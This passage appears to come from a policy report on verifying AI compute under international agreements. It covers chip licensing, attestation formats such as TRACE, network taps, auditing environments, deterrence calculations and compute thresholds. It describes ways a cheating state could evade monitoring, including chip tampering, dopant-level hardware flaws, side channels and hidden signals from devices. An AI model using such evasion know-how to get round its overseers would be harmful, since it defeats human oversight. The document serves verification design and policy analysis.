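| Fitted to existing hardware | Faster to deploy, with less help from the manufacturer | Easier to disconnect from the chip |
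| New firmware | Works on existing chips | Relies on their limited security and is hard for outsiders to audit |
| New software | Fast to deploy | Easy to modify or replace |

They see most promise in replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, with one that contains a guarantee processor. The processor could check the data going to and from the AI chip without relying on the chip's own record of its work. Their rough guess is that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme.

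### Chips that need a licence

Certificates don't help with a cluster whose owner never submits any. Baker and colleagues suggest combining them with offline licensing, under which a chip must regularly send its latest certificates to the verifier and receive a signed confirmation in return. If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the chip loses some or all of its functions. A hidden cluster would soon become useless, even if no inspector found it.

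How soon a hidden cluster would stop working depends on the length of its licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a flexHEG chip might have to install an update every three months to keep running. If a licence lasted that long, the owner of the example cluster could hide it just after a renewal and finish the 90-day run. A 30-day licence would still allow about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. To keep the cluster below the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, licences would have to last no more than nine days. Petrie and colleagues would make the update interval adjustable for reasons like this, but shorter licences also give technical faults more chances to interrupt service for honest owners.

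Licensing would not necessarily require new chips. Petrie and Aarne think the manufacturer may be able to add it to existing chips through a firmware update, although the licensing would then be only as secure as those chips already are.

A greater political difficulty is that whoever signs the licences could shut down another country's data centres. One answer is to require several parties to approve any refusal. Baker and colleagues also describe a version in which the verifier can see licences but can't withhold them. The prover would set aside a few of its own chips to grant all its licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. Sabotaging the licensing chips could still shut down the data centres, so the prover would need backups in secure places.

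### What current products attest

Chipmakers already sell some of the parts needed for this. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains the two main ones. With secure boot, a device uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on its firmware, and won't start anything the manufacturer hasn't signed. With remote attestation, the device signs a measurement of its software for someone elsewhere to check. Unlike secure boot, this requires the device to keep a secret key.

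*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general attestation architecture published by the internet's main standards body. The architecture does not prescribe what the signed claims contain. A claim about chip-hours could therefore use the same system, but someone would first have to define the claim and build a trustworthy way to measure chip-hours.

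MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, divides the evidence into three layers. The first identifies the machine and its firmware, the second identifies the application its operator installed, and the third covers the behaviour of the running system. The first layer includes attestation by AI accelerators, but only as information, not as a requirement.

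None of this establishes what a workload is for. A measurement can confirm that a machine loaded a program the verifier already knows. But if that program reads its data and settings from separate files, the measurement may be the same whether the program trains a small chemistry model or a frontier language model. The verifier would also need evidence about those files and what the program did with them.

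Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it, has a similar limit. It lets a customer confirm which software is handling its data and prevents the cloud provider from seeing that data. It also hides the workload from the provider, which makes the provider's records less useful for tracing. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Large training runs need thousands of chips, so certifying one chip at a time would fall well short of what the chain requires.

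### TRACE, a portable certificate

A certificate is easier to use if different companies and countries can read it. TRACE (Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a 2026 attempt at a common format. OPAQUE, the company whose system locks weights to approved hardware, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August, OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

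OPAQUE's chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that, once widely adopted, TRACE could prove what AI agents actually did. The published draft covers less than that. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments. It is a single signed file with these main fields:

- the model's name and version, and a fingerprint of its weights
- the type of secure hardware, and a measurement of the software on it
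- a fingerprint of the policy that applied to the agent, and whether the system enforced it
- the sensitivity of the data
- the number of times the agent used outside tools, and a fingerprint of the log of those uses
- a link to a public register that accepts additions but no deletions.

The fingerprint of the weights would help with tracing, because a verifier could compare it with a declared model's fingerprint. But the sample has no field for a chip's serial number, its holder, the chip-hours or a training run. A training certificate would need all of these, plus fingerprints of the weights at the start and end of the run. The register contains only the records that people file, so it can't reveal a job for which nobody filed one.

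These omissions are reasonable in a format made for AI agents. The draft supports certain Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia's H100, and its developers warn that they may still make changes that break existing software. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, adds that a TRACE record does not prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or legal. TRACE also depends on the security of its hardware and does not protect that hardware against attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation.

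### Trusting a rival's chips

The most damaging objection is that on-chip certificates replace trust in intermediaries with trust in the chip's maker. Chinese inspectors would have to trust signatures from chips designed by American companies, and vice versa. A designer could hide a way to switch off the logs or sign false ones, perhaps on its government's orders. People with physical access to the chips could also defeat their security. According to Baker and colleagues, lone researchers with small budgets had done this to leading companies' hardware several times by 2025. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

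Shavit proposes inspecting chips for signs of physical attack. He accepts that an owner with unlimited access can undermine a chip's attestation, but says that most such attacks damage the chip in ways very hard to hide from a later inspection. To conceal a large run, the owner would have to tamper with thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to find only one. This argument depends on how well inspectors recognise tampering. In the earlier example, 300 checks had a 95% chance of finding a run that used 1% of chips. If the owner had tampered with all of those chips and inspectors recognised the tampering in only one in ten of those they checked, the chance would fall to 26%, and raising it back to 95% would take about 3,000 checks.

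When a chip's designer isn't trusted, Shavit recommends an open-source root of trust, the small part of a chip on which its other security checks depend. Google's OpenTitan project had produced one by 2023, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to include another, Caliptra, in their chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier would still have to confirm that the open component controls the chip's security and isn't a decoy.

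One proposal is for a laboratory to check a random sample of chips by stripping each one layer by layer, scanning it with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the published design. The two sides could also start up an approved machine together and record its measurements, so that neither had to rely on the manufacturer to say what a correct attestation looks like. If one side later discovered that someone had stolen a signing key, it could revoke the key. These checks would require chipmakers to disclose valuable designs, though the scans could be limited to the security component.

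These replies are convincing enough for a government that regulates its own companies, because it can choose a chipmaker it trusts and punish tampering in court. Between rivals, the replies depend on disclosures and inspections that neither side has agreed to. Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, on-chip methods will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, although they don't rule out that existing features are secure enough. They see separate verification devices as a possible solution, because these can be simpler than an AI chip and the verifier can help design and build them.

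## The case for measuring compute from outside the chip

A government that doesn't trust a rival's AI chips can still monitor the cables that connect them. Supporters of outside measurement think countries such as the United States and China will never agree on a chip that both trust, however open its design. These supporters would leave the chips as they are and fit existing data centres with separate instruments.

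Cankaya's June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a full system of this kind. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government that works with all of its companies to hide a violation, so its business records may be worthless, and the verifier is a rival government that would use any inspection to steal model weights and code.

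### Why rivals may never trust the same chip

Scanning sample chips under an electron microscope may not expose a hidden flaw. Cankaya cites researchers who created one by altering only the dopants, the traces of other elements that factories add to silicon to control how it conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, which made the flaw nearly impossible to see. One reader of the draft replied that tests of the chip's output would catch this flaw, but accepted the wider point that attackers are ingenious.

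According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. This is a discouraging precedent for AI chips, which are among the most complex objects people make.

Off-chip devices could be deployed sooner than new on-chip features, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). New on-chip features might need the active help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and chips with those features would take several years to become a meaningful part of the world's stock. Off-chip devices can do one narrow job and don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and deploying them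 might take as little as several months of focused work.

They still consider the confidential computing in existing chips extremely useful, and suggest running it alongside network devices so that a flaw in one would not defeat both. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to chips that two rivals could both trust.

### Where to put the taps

A network tap copies the data passing over a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep evidence for regulators, and Germany's main exchange installed 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt. The exchanges trust their own equipment, but a treaty tap would have to work in the data centre of a government that distrusts the tap's maker.

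The cost depends on which cables the taps cover. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, gives these estimates:

| Cables | What the traffic shows | Share of data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside world | Users' requests, the model's replies, operators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Data read for training, weights loaded and saved | 0.3–0.5% |
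| Optical cables between groups of chips | Intermediate results of training and inference | 0.2–1.5% |

Tapping the outside cables is cheap because text uses little bandwidth. A group of 256 GPUs might produce 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 250 bytes each, including packaging, that is about 0.77 gigabits per second, which one inexpensive network card can handle. At the same rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya estimates that the parts to fingerprint 100 times that traffic would cost $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

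Training is harder to observe from the edge of the building, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another. The verifier could treat a whole training cluster as one sealed unit and tap only the cables that leave it, or also tap the cables to storage and between chips. Chip-to-chip traffic is too heavy to record in full, so the taps would have to sample it at random.

Even then, some traffic would never reach a tap. Google can connect more than 9,000 TPUs in a single group, and Cankaya warns that a leading training run could finish inside one group without sending traffic over the cables between groups. Many new racks also use copper cables, and a simple optical tap can't copy the traffic on them. Tapping copper would require help from equipment makers and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

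A less intrusive option is to measure only how much data passes between chips and how fast. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts this with taps, which usually collect the data itself. Measuring only volume and speed reveals less about a company's secrets, but it can't link a workload to a particular model.

### From a fingerprint to a verdict

In Cankaya's design, the taps record everything that crosses a monitored cable, and the verifier later examines a random sample. A request to a chatbot would leave evidence as follows:

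1. The request enters a monitored group of servers and the reply leaves over the same cable, mixed with file transfers and other users' traffic. The tap doesn't try to tell them apart.
2. The tap computes fingerprints of small batches of data and sends them to both sides. Each side notes when they arrive, because a timestamp from the tap could carry a hidden message in its last digits.
3. The prover keeps the original data, or enough information to regenerate it exactly. It also writes a manifest, which states which fingerprints belong to which file or job.
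4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The prover feeds that data into an auditing environment, a small set of isolated computers inside its own facility. They check the data against the fingerprints and repeat the declared computation.
6. Software in the auditing environment checks whether the work was training or inference, whether it used an approved model and whether the rules allowed it.
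7. The computers release a short verdict to both sides. If they find no problem, the verdict may contain only the fingerprints they checked.

The verifier therefore holds commitments to all the monitored traffic but never sees the traffic itself. Because the evidence stays available, the verifier can also examine old traffic with better software later, and anyone cheating would have to guess what that future software might detect.

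The prover fails the challenge outright if it can't produce data that matches a fingerprint. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the workload or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so both sides must investigate. They must also investigate if the auditing computers disagree with one another, in which case no verdict is released.

Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination of commitments and private checks, but they would send the data to a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together. If the audit stays inside the prover's facility, confidential data never has to leave, even in encrypted form. However, this requires guarding an auditing environment in every monitored data centre, and a leak from any one of them could expose valuable secrets.

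Cankaya wants this much detail because totals reveal little about how a developer used its chips. A correct figure for training FLOP wouldn't show which model the chips trained or whether the developer had reported it. The system is meant to identify every forward pass (one passage of data through a model). One reader thought this too ambitious for now and preferred to start with the machine readings that cloud providers already collect. Those readings could be used to flag a cluster as "potentially training" and trigger an inspection without proof.

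### How each side checks the other's devices

The auditing computers and taps contain complex electronics, so each side trusts only the devices it supplied. The parts that both sides must trust have no electronics that could run hidden instructions. An optical splitter, for example, joins glass fibres so that the light in one continues into two. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory at short notice.

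The verifier supplies the taps, which worries the prover because the taps read all its traffic. A splitter therefore gives the prover a copy of everything a tap sends out. The prover computes the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.

A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, then sends it on in batches or after random delays. The prover could alter the fingerprints on the way, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's tap, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

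In the auditing environment, at least three sets of computers do the same work. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different set. The sets come from different supply chains and receive identical data, and splitters let each set compare its result with the others before anything leaves the environment. The verifier's challenges enter through a data diode, a link that carries light in only one direction.

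Repeating an AI computation also takes fast chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple processor supervise each fast chip. The processor gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, then compares the two results itself. A compromised chip can't copy an answer it hasn't seen, so it has to do the calculation correctly to pass.

Some information could still leak. A malicious device could block the verdict by deliberately giving a wrong answer, and the missing verdict would convey one bit of information. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

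The prover might also avoid the taps by sending data out as radio waves or through the building's power lines. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey also by Cankaya, proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. The aim is to hold hidden communication below kilobits per second, since eliminating it would be much harder. Nobody has yet established how much forbidden work a cheating prover could do at that speed.

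Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap based on the same principle, in which processors from parties that distrust each other check one another's fingerprints. Engineers still have to build it and try to break it. They also need a secure way to install and power these devices, and to raise an alarm when two of them disagree. An attacker could practise in secret on a replica and strike only with a method that had worked reliably.

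### Targets for cost and speed

Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Deployment should take weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new AI chips and favours parts that manufacturers already sell.

The lower cost target looks plausible for the taps at the edge of a data centre, but the $885,000 estimate covers only their main components. The full system also needs enclosures, guards, storage and auditing computers. Even without these, tapping the traffic between chips could take the cost above 1%.

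Cankaya's schedule is also more ambitious than the Oxford forecast. Harack and colleagues think the devices alone might be ready in several months, but they expect it to take a few years of serious effort before countries could verify rules on data centre computing. They note that many questions about the cost, time and difficulty of large-scale deployment remain open.

### What it takes to deter a cheat

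A secret attacker needs only one success to steal a file, so defenders usually try to block every attack. Cankaya argues that a treaty verifier has an easier job, because a government that wants to appear compliant must escape detection every time. The verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, describes the goal as making the expected return of cheating negative. The condition is

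chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose a government values the gain from a forbidden project at 10 units and the loss from being caught at 50. Verification deters the project if the chance of detection is above 20%. If the project accounts for one in every 1,000 workloads, 100 random checks have a 9.5% chance of finding it. The expected loss is then about 4.8 units, so cheating is still worthwhile. With 300 checks, the chance rises to 26% and the expected loss to 13 units, enough to deter the project.

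The number of checks needed depends on the share of workloads that are forbidden, not on the size of the data centre. The same 300 checks would be enough for the 30,000-chip example cluster or for one ten times as large, so a few racks of auditing computers might be enough to check a huge facility. As with chip inspections, this holds only if the workloads are picked at random and the checks detect every forbidden workload they examine.

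Better instruments can raise the chance of detection, but not the penalty for being caught. If the government valued the gain at 60 units, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might value the gain that highly, and the other parties could then deter it only by threatening a much heavier penalty.

### Adding power meters and memory tests

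Taps could miss a hidden connection, so other instruments would provide a useful independent check. Baker and colleagues treat taps and analog sensors, such as power meters, as two separate layers of verification. They also classify flexHEG, with its guarantee processor, as a form of tap.

The tap layer would compare the data passing between chips with the declared workload. For this to work, researchers must show that a record of this traffic can prove a cluster ran the declared workload and nothing else. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem and think the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips.

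The sensor layer reruns parts of the declared work on physically secured computers and uses power readings to account for compute. The accounting requires a good estimate of how efficiently the cluster could run each job. The reruns require ways to recognise code and data that a cheat has designed to pass them. Both sensors and taps could work with existing AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round either layer until research makes substantial progress.

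Cankaya adds an optional test of the chips' memory. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that had kept some memory free for a secret job would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere. Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 for reading local memory. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet used this delay to tell one server's memory from another's. The test would also interrupt normal work, for tens of minutes if it covered only the fast memory of a group of servers and for hours if it included their disks.

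### Can the auditors repeat the work exactly?

Readers of the working paper raised several objections. One was that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave identically each time, and a single update could break this. Honest companies would have to give up useful tools or rebuild their systems, and might move important work to unmonitored data centres.

Cankaya had a good answer for inference. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Cankaya argues that auditors can reproduce that order if the prover avoids certain operations whose order varies and records five things: the chip type, the exact weights, how the work was divided among the chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya demonstrated exact replay with Qwen3 4B,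 a small open language model, and the critic conceded the point for inference.

Training remains difficult to audit. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an auditor can't repeat a randomly chosen step without a saved copy of the weights from just before it. The critic also argued that exact repetition is not normal practice in training. Cankaya agreed that training is a different problem, and suggested starting with inference and testing finished models until methods for training are ready.

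This limits what the system could contribute to tracing in its early years. On a cluster declared for inference, auditors could look for secret training by checking whether the declared requests and replies explain the traffic. They would have much less evidence for the last step in tracing, which is showing that a declared training run produced a particular model.

### When an alarm may be a fault

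A failed check isn't enough to establish cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and auditing software can misjudge an unusual case. If the verifier treats every failure as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts faults as an excuse too readily, a cheat can use the same excuse.

Critics thought this undermined the deterrence argument, especially where AI "inspector agents" judge what a workload was for. If such an agent wrongly flagged 1% of honest workloads, the 300 checks in the earlier example would produce, on average, about three false alarms and only 0.3 real detections. An alarm would be ten times as likely to be false as true, and a cheat could wait until the verifier got used to ignoring alarms.

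Excuses also lower the expected penalty for cheating. If the prover could pass off half of all real detections as malfunctions, the expected penalty in the example would fall from 13 units to 6.5, below the gain of 10. The verifier would need about 510 checks instead of 300 to raise it above 10, and the extra checks would produce more false alarms.

Cankaya recognises the problem and proposes that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agree on a procedure for disclosing more and more evidence until they can attribute a failure to error or malice. The working paper doesn't set out that procedure, partly because Cankaya regards the investigation as a political question. The critics replied that the false-alarm rate comes from the detector itself and limits what any investigation can establish.

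The objection is strongest for judgements about purpose, such as whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud. Tracing mostly involves more factual questions, such as whether a workload used an approved model. If auditors can repeat the computation exactly, they can answer such questions with few false alarms. If they can repeat it only approximately, as may be true of training, they have to allow some difference between the results, and a cheat can try to stay within that margin.

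### Connected data centres and unlisted chips

A developer might train one model across several data centres. The links between them carry a great deal of data and may run long distances outside any guarded building. A reader asked whether the system would have to forbid training across sites, since data leaving one site could go to chips that nobody monitors. The reader suggested monitoring every site and requiring the fingerprints of data leaving one to match those of data arriving at another.

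Cankaya would treat each cluster as a separate unit and sample the links between clusters at random, so that the prover couldn't predict which link the verifier would examine. Cankaya also expects future clusters to be so large that developers will rarely need to combine sites for the main stage of training. Harack and colleagues instead plan for a future in which developers can train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, a verifier would have to tap many more buildings and secure the links between them, and the low cost estimates for a single large data centre would no longer be a good guide.

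The system also can't monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. One reader pointed out that even if the rivals need no shared chips, they still need a shared, trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this very important problem has to be solved first, but left it outside the design and expected the solutions to be more political than technical. Baker and colleagues would look for hidden sites partly through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

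## The case that a working chain would still fail its purpose

Some critics think the chain would still fail even if the rivals got every chip into the registry and made every tap accurate and every certificate correct. They object that the evidence reveals too much, or that the amount of computing used is too weak a guide to what a model can do.

### Evidence that reassures a rival also informs it

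Governments seldom agree to limit their arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to admit inspectors because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, that each government fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by opening its sites to inspectors.

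In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future periods, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches a project that hasn't yet succeeded, *S* is the value the deal creates, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the project's cost. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, because the deal ends if the project succeeds and becomes visible or if monitors catch it first.

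With the hypothetical values λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *k* = 1 and *G* = 60, τ must be at least 44%. If the gain rises to 100, τ must be at least 89%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a ceiling on openness, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If the ceiling were 60%, a deal would be possible in the first case but not in the second. Without the ceiling, the two states could always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

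Coe and Vaynman support the model with case studies. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. The arms races in these cases and the Cold War account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share indicates how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

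Mark Daley's essay in War on the Rocks applies this reasoning to the proposal that the US and China be required to declare large training runs. A cluster is big and hard to move, like a missile silo, but it can serve companies, spies and soldiers at once, much as a fermenter can make beer or biological weapons. An inspector checking a declared run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, openness would do less harm to a country where private companies own the data centres and the press reports on them, so the two sides might want quite different rules.

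Better analysis tools can make governments more reluctant to share data. Cankaya counts it as a strength that a verifier could re-examine old traffic with better software. Daley sees this as a drawback, because a government must consider what a rival's future systems might infer from data it hands over today. Withholding data can also lead to more withholding, because domestic opponents demand extra access, which revives the government's original fear of spying.

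Similarly, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

A declaration must also come early enough to serve as a warning. In Cankaya's design, the verifier may ask about a fingerprint weeks or months later, when the example cluster could already have finished its 90-day run. The trained model would then be easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte and thinks a state might never be able to prove that it had deleted every copy. Daley therefore wants evidence during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

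There may also be no agreement to verify. Daley accepts that a government expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to warn a rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours controls because it is behind and intends to cheat. Working devices would address the worry about cheating, and a duty to declare would let both countries keep developing, but the country that is behind would still gain more from seeing the other's plans.

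### Separating the answer from the secret

The best reply is to build a system that reveals almost nothing beyond whether a developer complied, a property Daley calls filterability. The inspected party must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the same aim demonstrable control, but notes that an instrument's owner may have to reveal how it works to prove that it collects only the agreed data.

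Arms control history partly supports this reply. Harack and colleagues argue that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could do the same for AI without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The fingerprinting tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose follows this principle of verifying without exposing secrets, but its timestamps could still show when a cluster was busy unless the prover padded its traffic.

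*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) tested part of the idea on software. An AI auditor inside a sealed hardware environment answered questions about a private codebase and signed the results without releasing the code. It correctly distinguished compliant from non-compliant code, and a limit on questions held the possible leak to about 80 bits a session. That limit protects a company's weights much better than it protects a government's strategic facts. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 100 billion sessions, but a single session could reveal the size of four clusters, because 20 bits are enough to convey any whole number up to about a million.

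Daley also cites a study that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't settle what would happen across a whole regime facing a hostile state. For AI compute, separable disclosure is still a proposal, and some treaty designers don't want it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the shared technical body would pass on its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results unfiltered, and the United States and China would each judge compliance for themselves. Staff would face criminal penalties for leaks, but these can't stop a government from using what it has received.

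### What a threshold means after two years

A chain that accounts for every FLOP is useful only if training compute remains a fair guide to what a model can do. It becomes a worse guide as algorithmic efficiency improves, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about 3× to 4×. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.
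- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6×, from a 2024 study.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the figure at several times a year, and possibly ten times or more.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works.

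The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI estimate tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each score on an index of benchmarks, then averages the trends using subjective weights. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60× was too high, for several reasons, but also thought 3× was too low. Estimates based only on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, leave out gains from later training and from copying the behaviour of stronger models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and found rates higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

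Suppose a treaty sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after two years a developer can match the capability of a threshold-sized run with 10²⁶ / *g*² FLOP. The last column of the table shows how many of the example cluster's chips a developer would need to do this in 90 days at 40% utilisation. On the day the treaty takes effect, the number is about 32,000.

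| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 4× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

The bottom row is extrapolated from a disputed estimate, so its figure of nine chips is too weak a basis for a treaty. But even the top row implies that a developer could stay at a ninth of the threshold and produce a model that the treaty's drafters meant to catch.

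Compute and capability have already moved in opposite directions at one leading company. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to a post listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Yet GPT-5 is ahead by nearly a year of frontier progress on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. A compute threshold set between the two would have caught only the weaker model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the usual pattern.

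A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary work over time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold each year. At that rate, they would be 25 times as large after two years, and companies well behind the leaders would be filing declarations too.

### Lowering the threshold

Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold as efficiency improved. A treaty could easily provide for this, but the threshold can't keep falling indefinitely, because Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips working for months. If that means at least 1,000 chips for 90 days, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the limit after about three years if efficiency improves 3× a year, 18 months at 10×, or ten months at 60×. Faster chips would shorten all three periods.

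*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the gains from algorithmic progress appear only at large scale. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. Small hidden clusters may therefore benefit less than the headline rates suggest. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is ten billion times smaller than the threshold in the example, so the finding is weak evidence about a run that stays just under the limit.

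Governments could also try to slow the improvement itself. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, so that progress in one couldn't undo limits on another. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, but admits that such limits would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

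Daley's reply is more modest for a duty to declare. He treats compute as a warning sign that the parties would have to revise as the technology changed, which is reasonable as long as very large runs remain the usual route to the strongest models. Falling thresholds and research limits are still proposals, and neither has been tested against a government determined to evade it.

### Where a training run begins and ends

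A developer can also change its declared total without hiding anything, because a model goes through several stages and not all of them are obviously training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning another model wrote it.

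No developer has published this breakdown of a leading model's compute, so the amounts below are hypothetical. Each row adds another kind of work to the count.

| Work included | FLOP (× 10²⁵) | Declared total (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Weight changes in reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Attempts made during reinforcement learning | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| Synthetic data written by an older model | 2.0 | 11.0 |
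| Abandoned trial runs | 1.0 | 12.0 |

The developer could honestly declare any total from 6.0 × 10²⁵ to 12.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the rule. With a threshold of 10²⁶, it would have to declare the model only if synthetic data counted. If a run means only computation that changes a model's weights, the total is 6.6 × 10²⁵. This excludes the computation the model uses to make its attempts, which doesn't change the weights, even though the model learns from those attempts.

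Assuming 40% utilisation throughout, all this work would keep the example cluster busy for about 116 days, and pre-training would take 58 of them. A checker comparing chip-hours with the declaration would find half the time unexplained, even though the developer had followed the narrowest rule.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. It takes much less compute than training the smaller model from scratch. If it takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including generating the larger model's replies, the smaller model counted alone reaches 3% of the threshold. Adding the larger model's total, including synthetic data, brings the figure to 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 38 times as much. A strict regulator could also count the training of the older model that generated the synthetic data, and of that model's predecessors.

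A developer can improve a finished model's results without any more training, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty for this use of compute. Barnett thinks monitoring may still catch the largest cases, since very long reasoning could require big clusters that inspectors already watch.

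### Counting everything that went into a model

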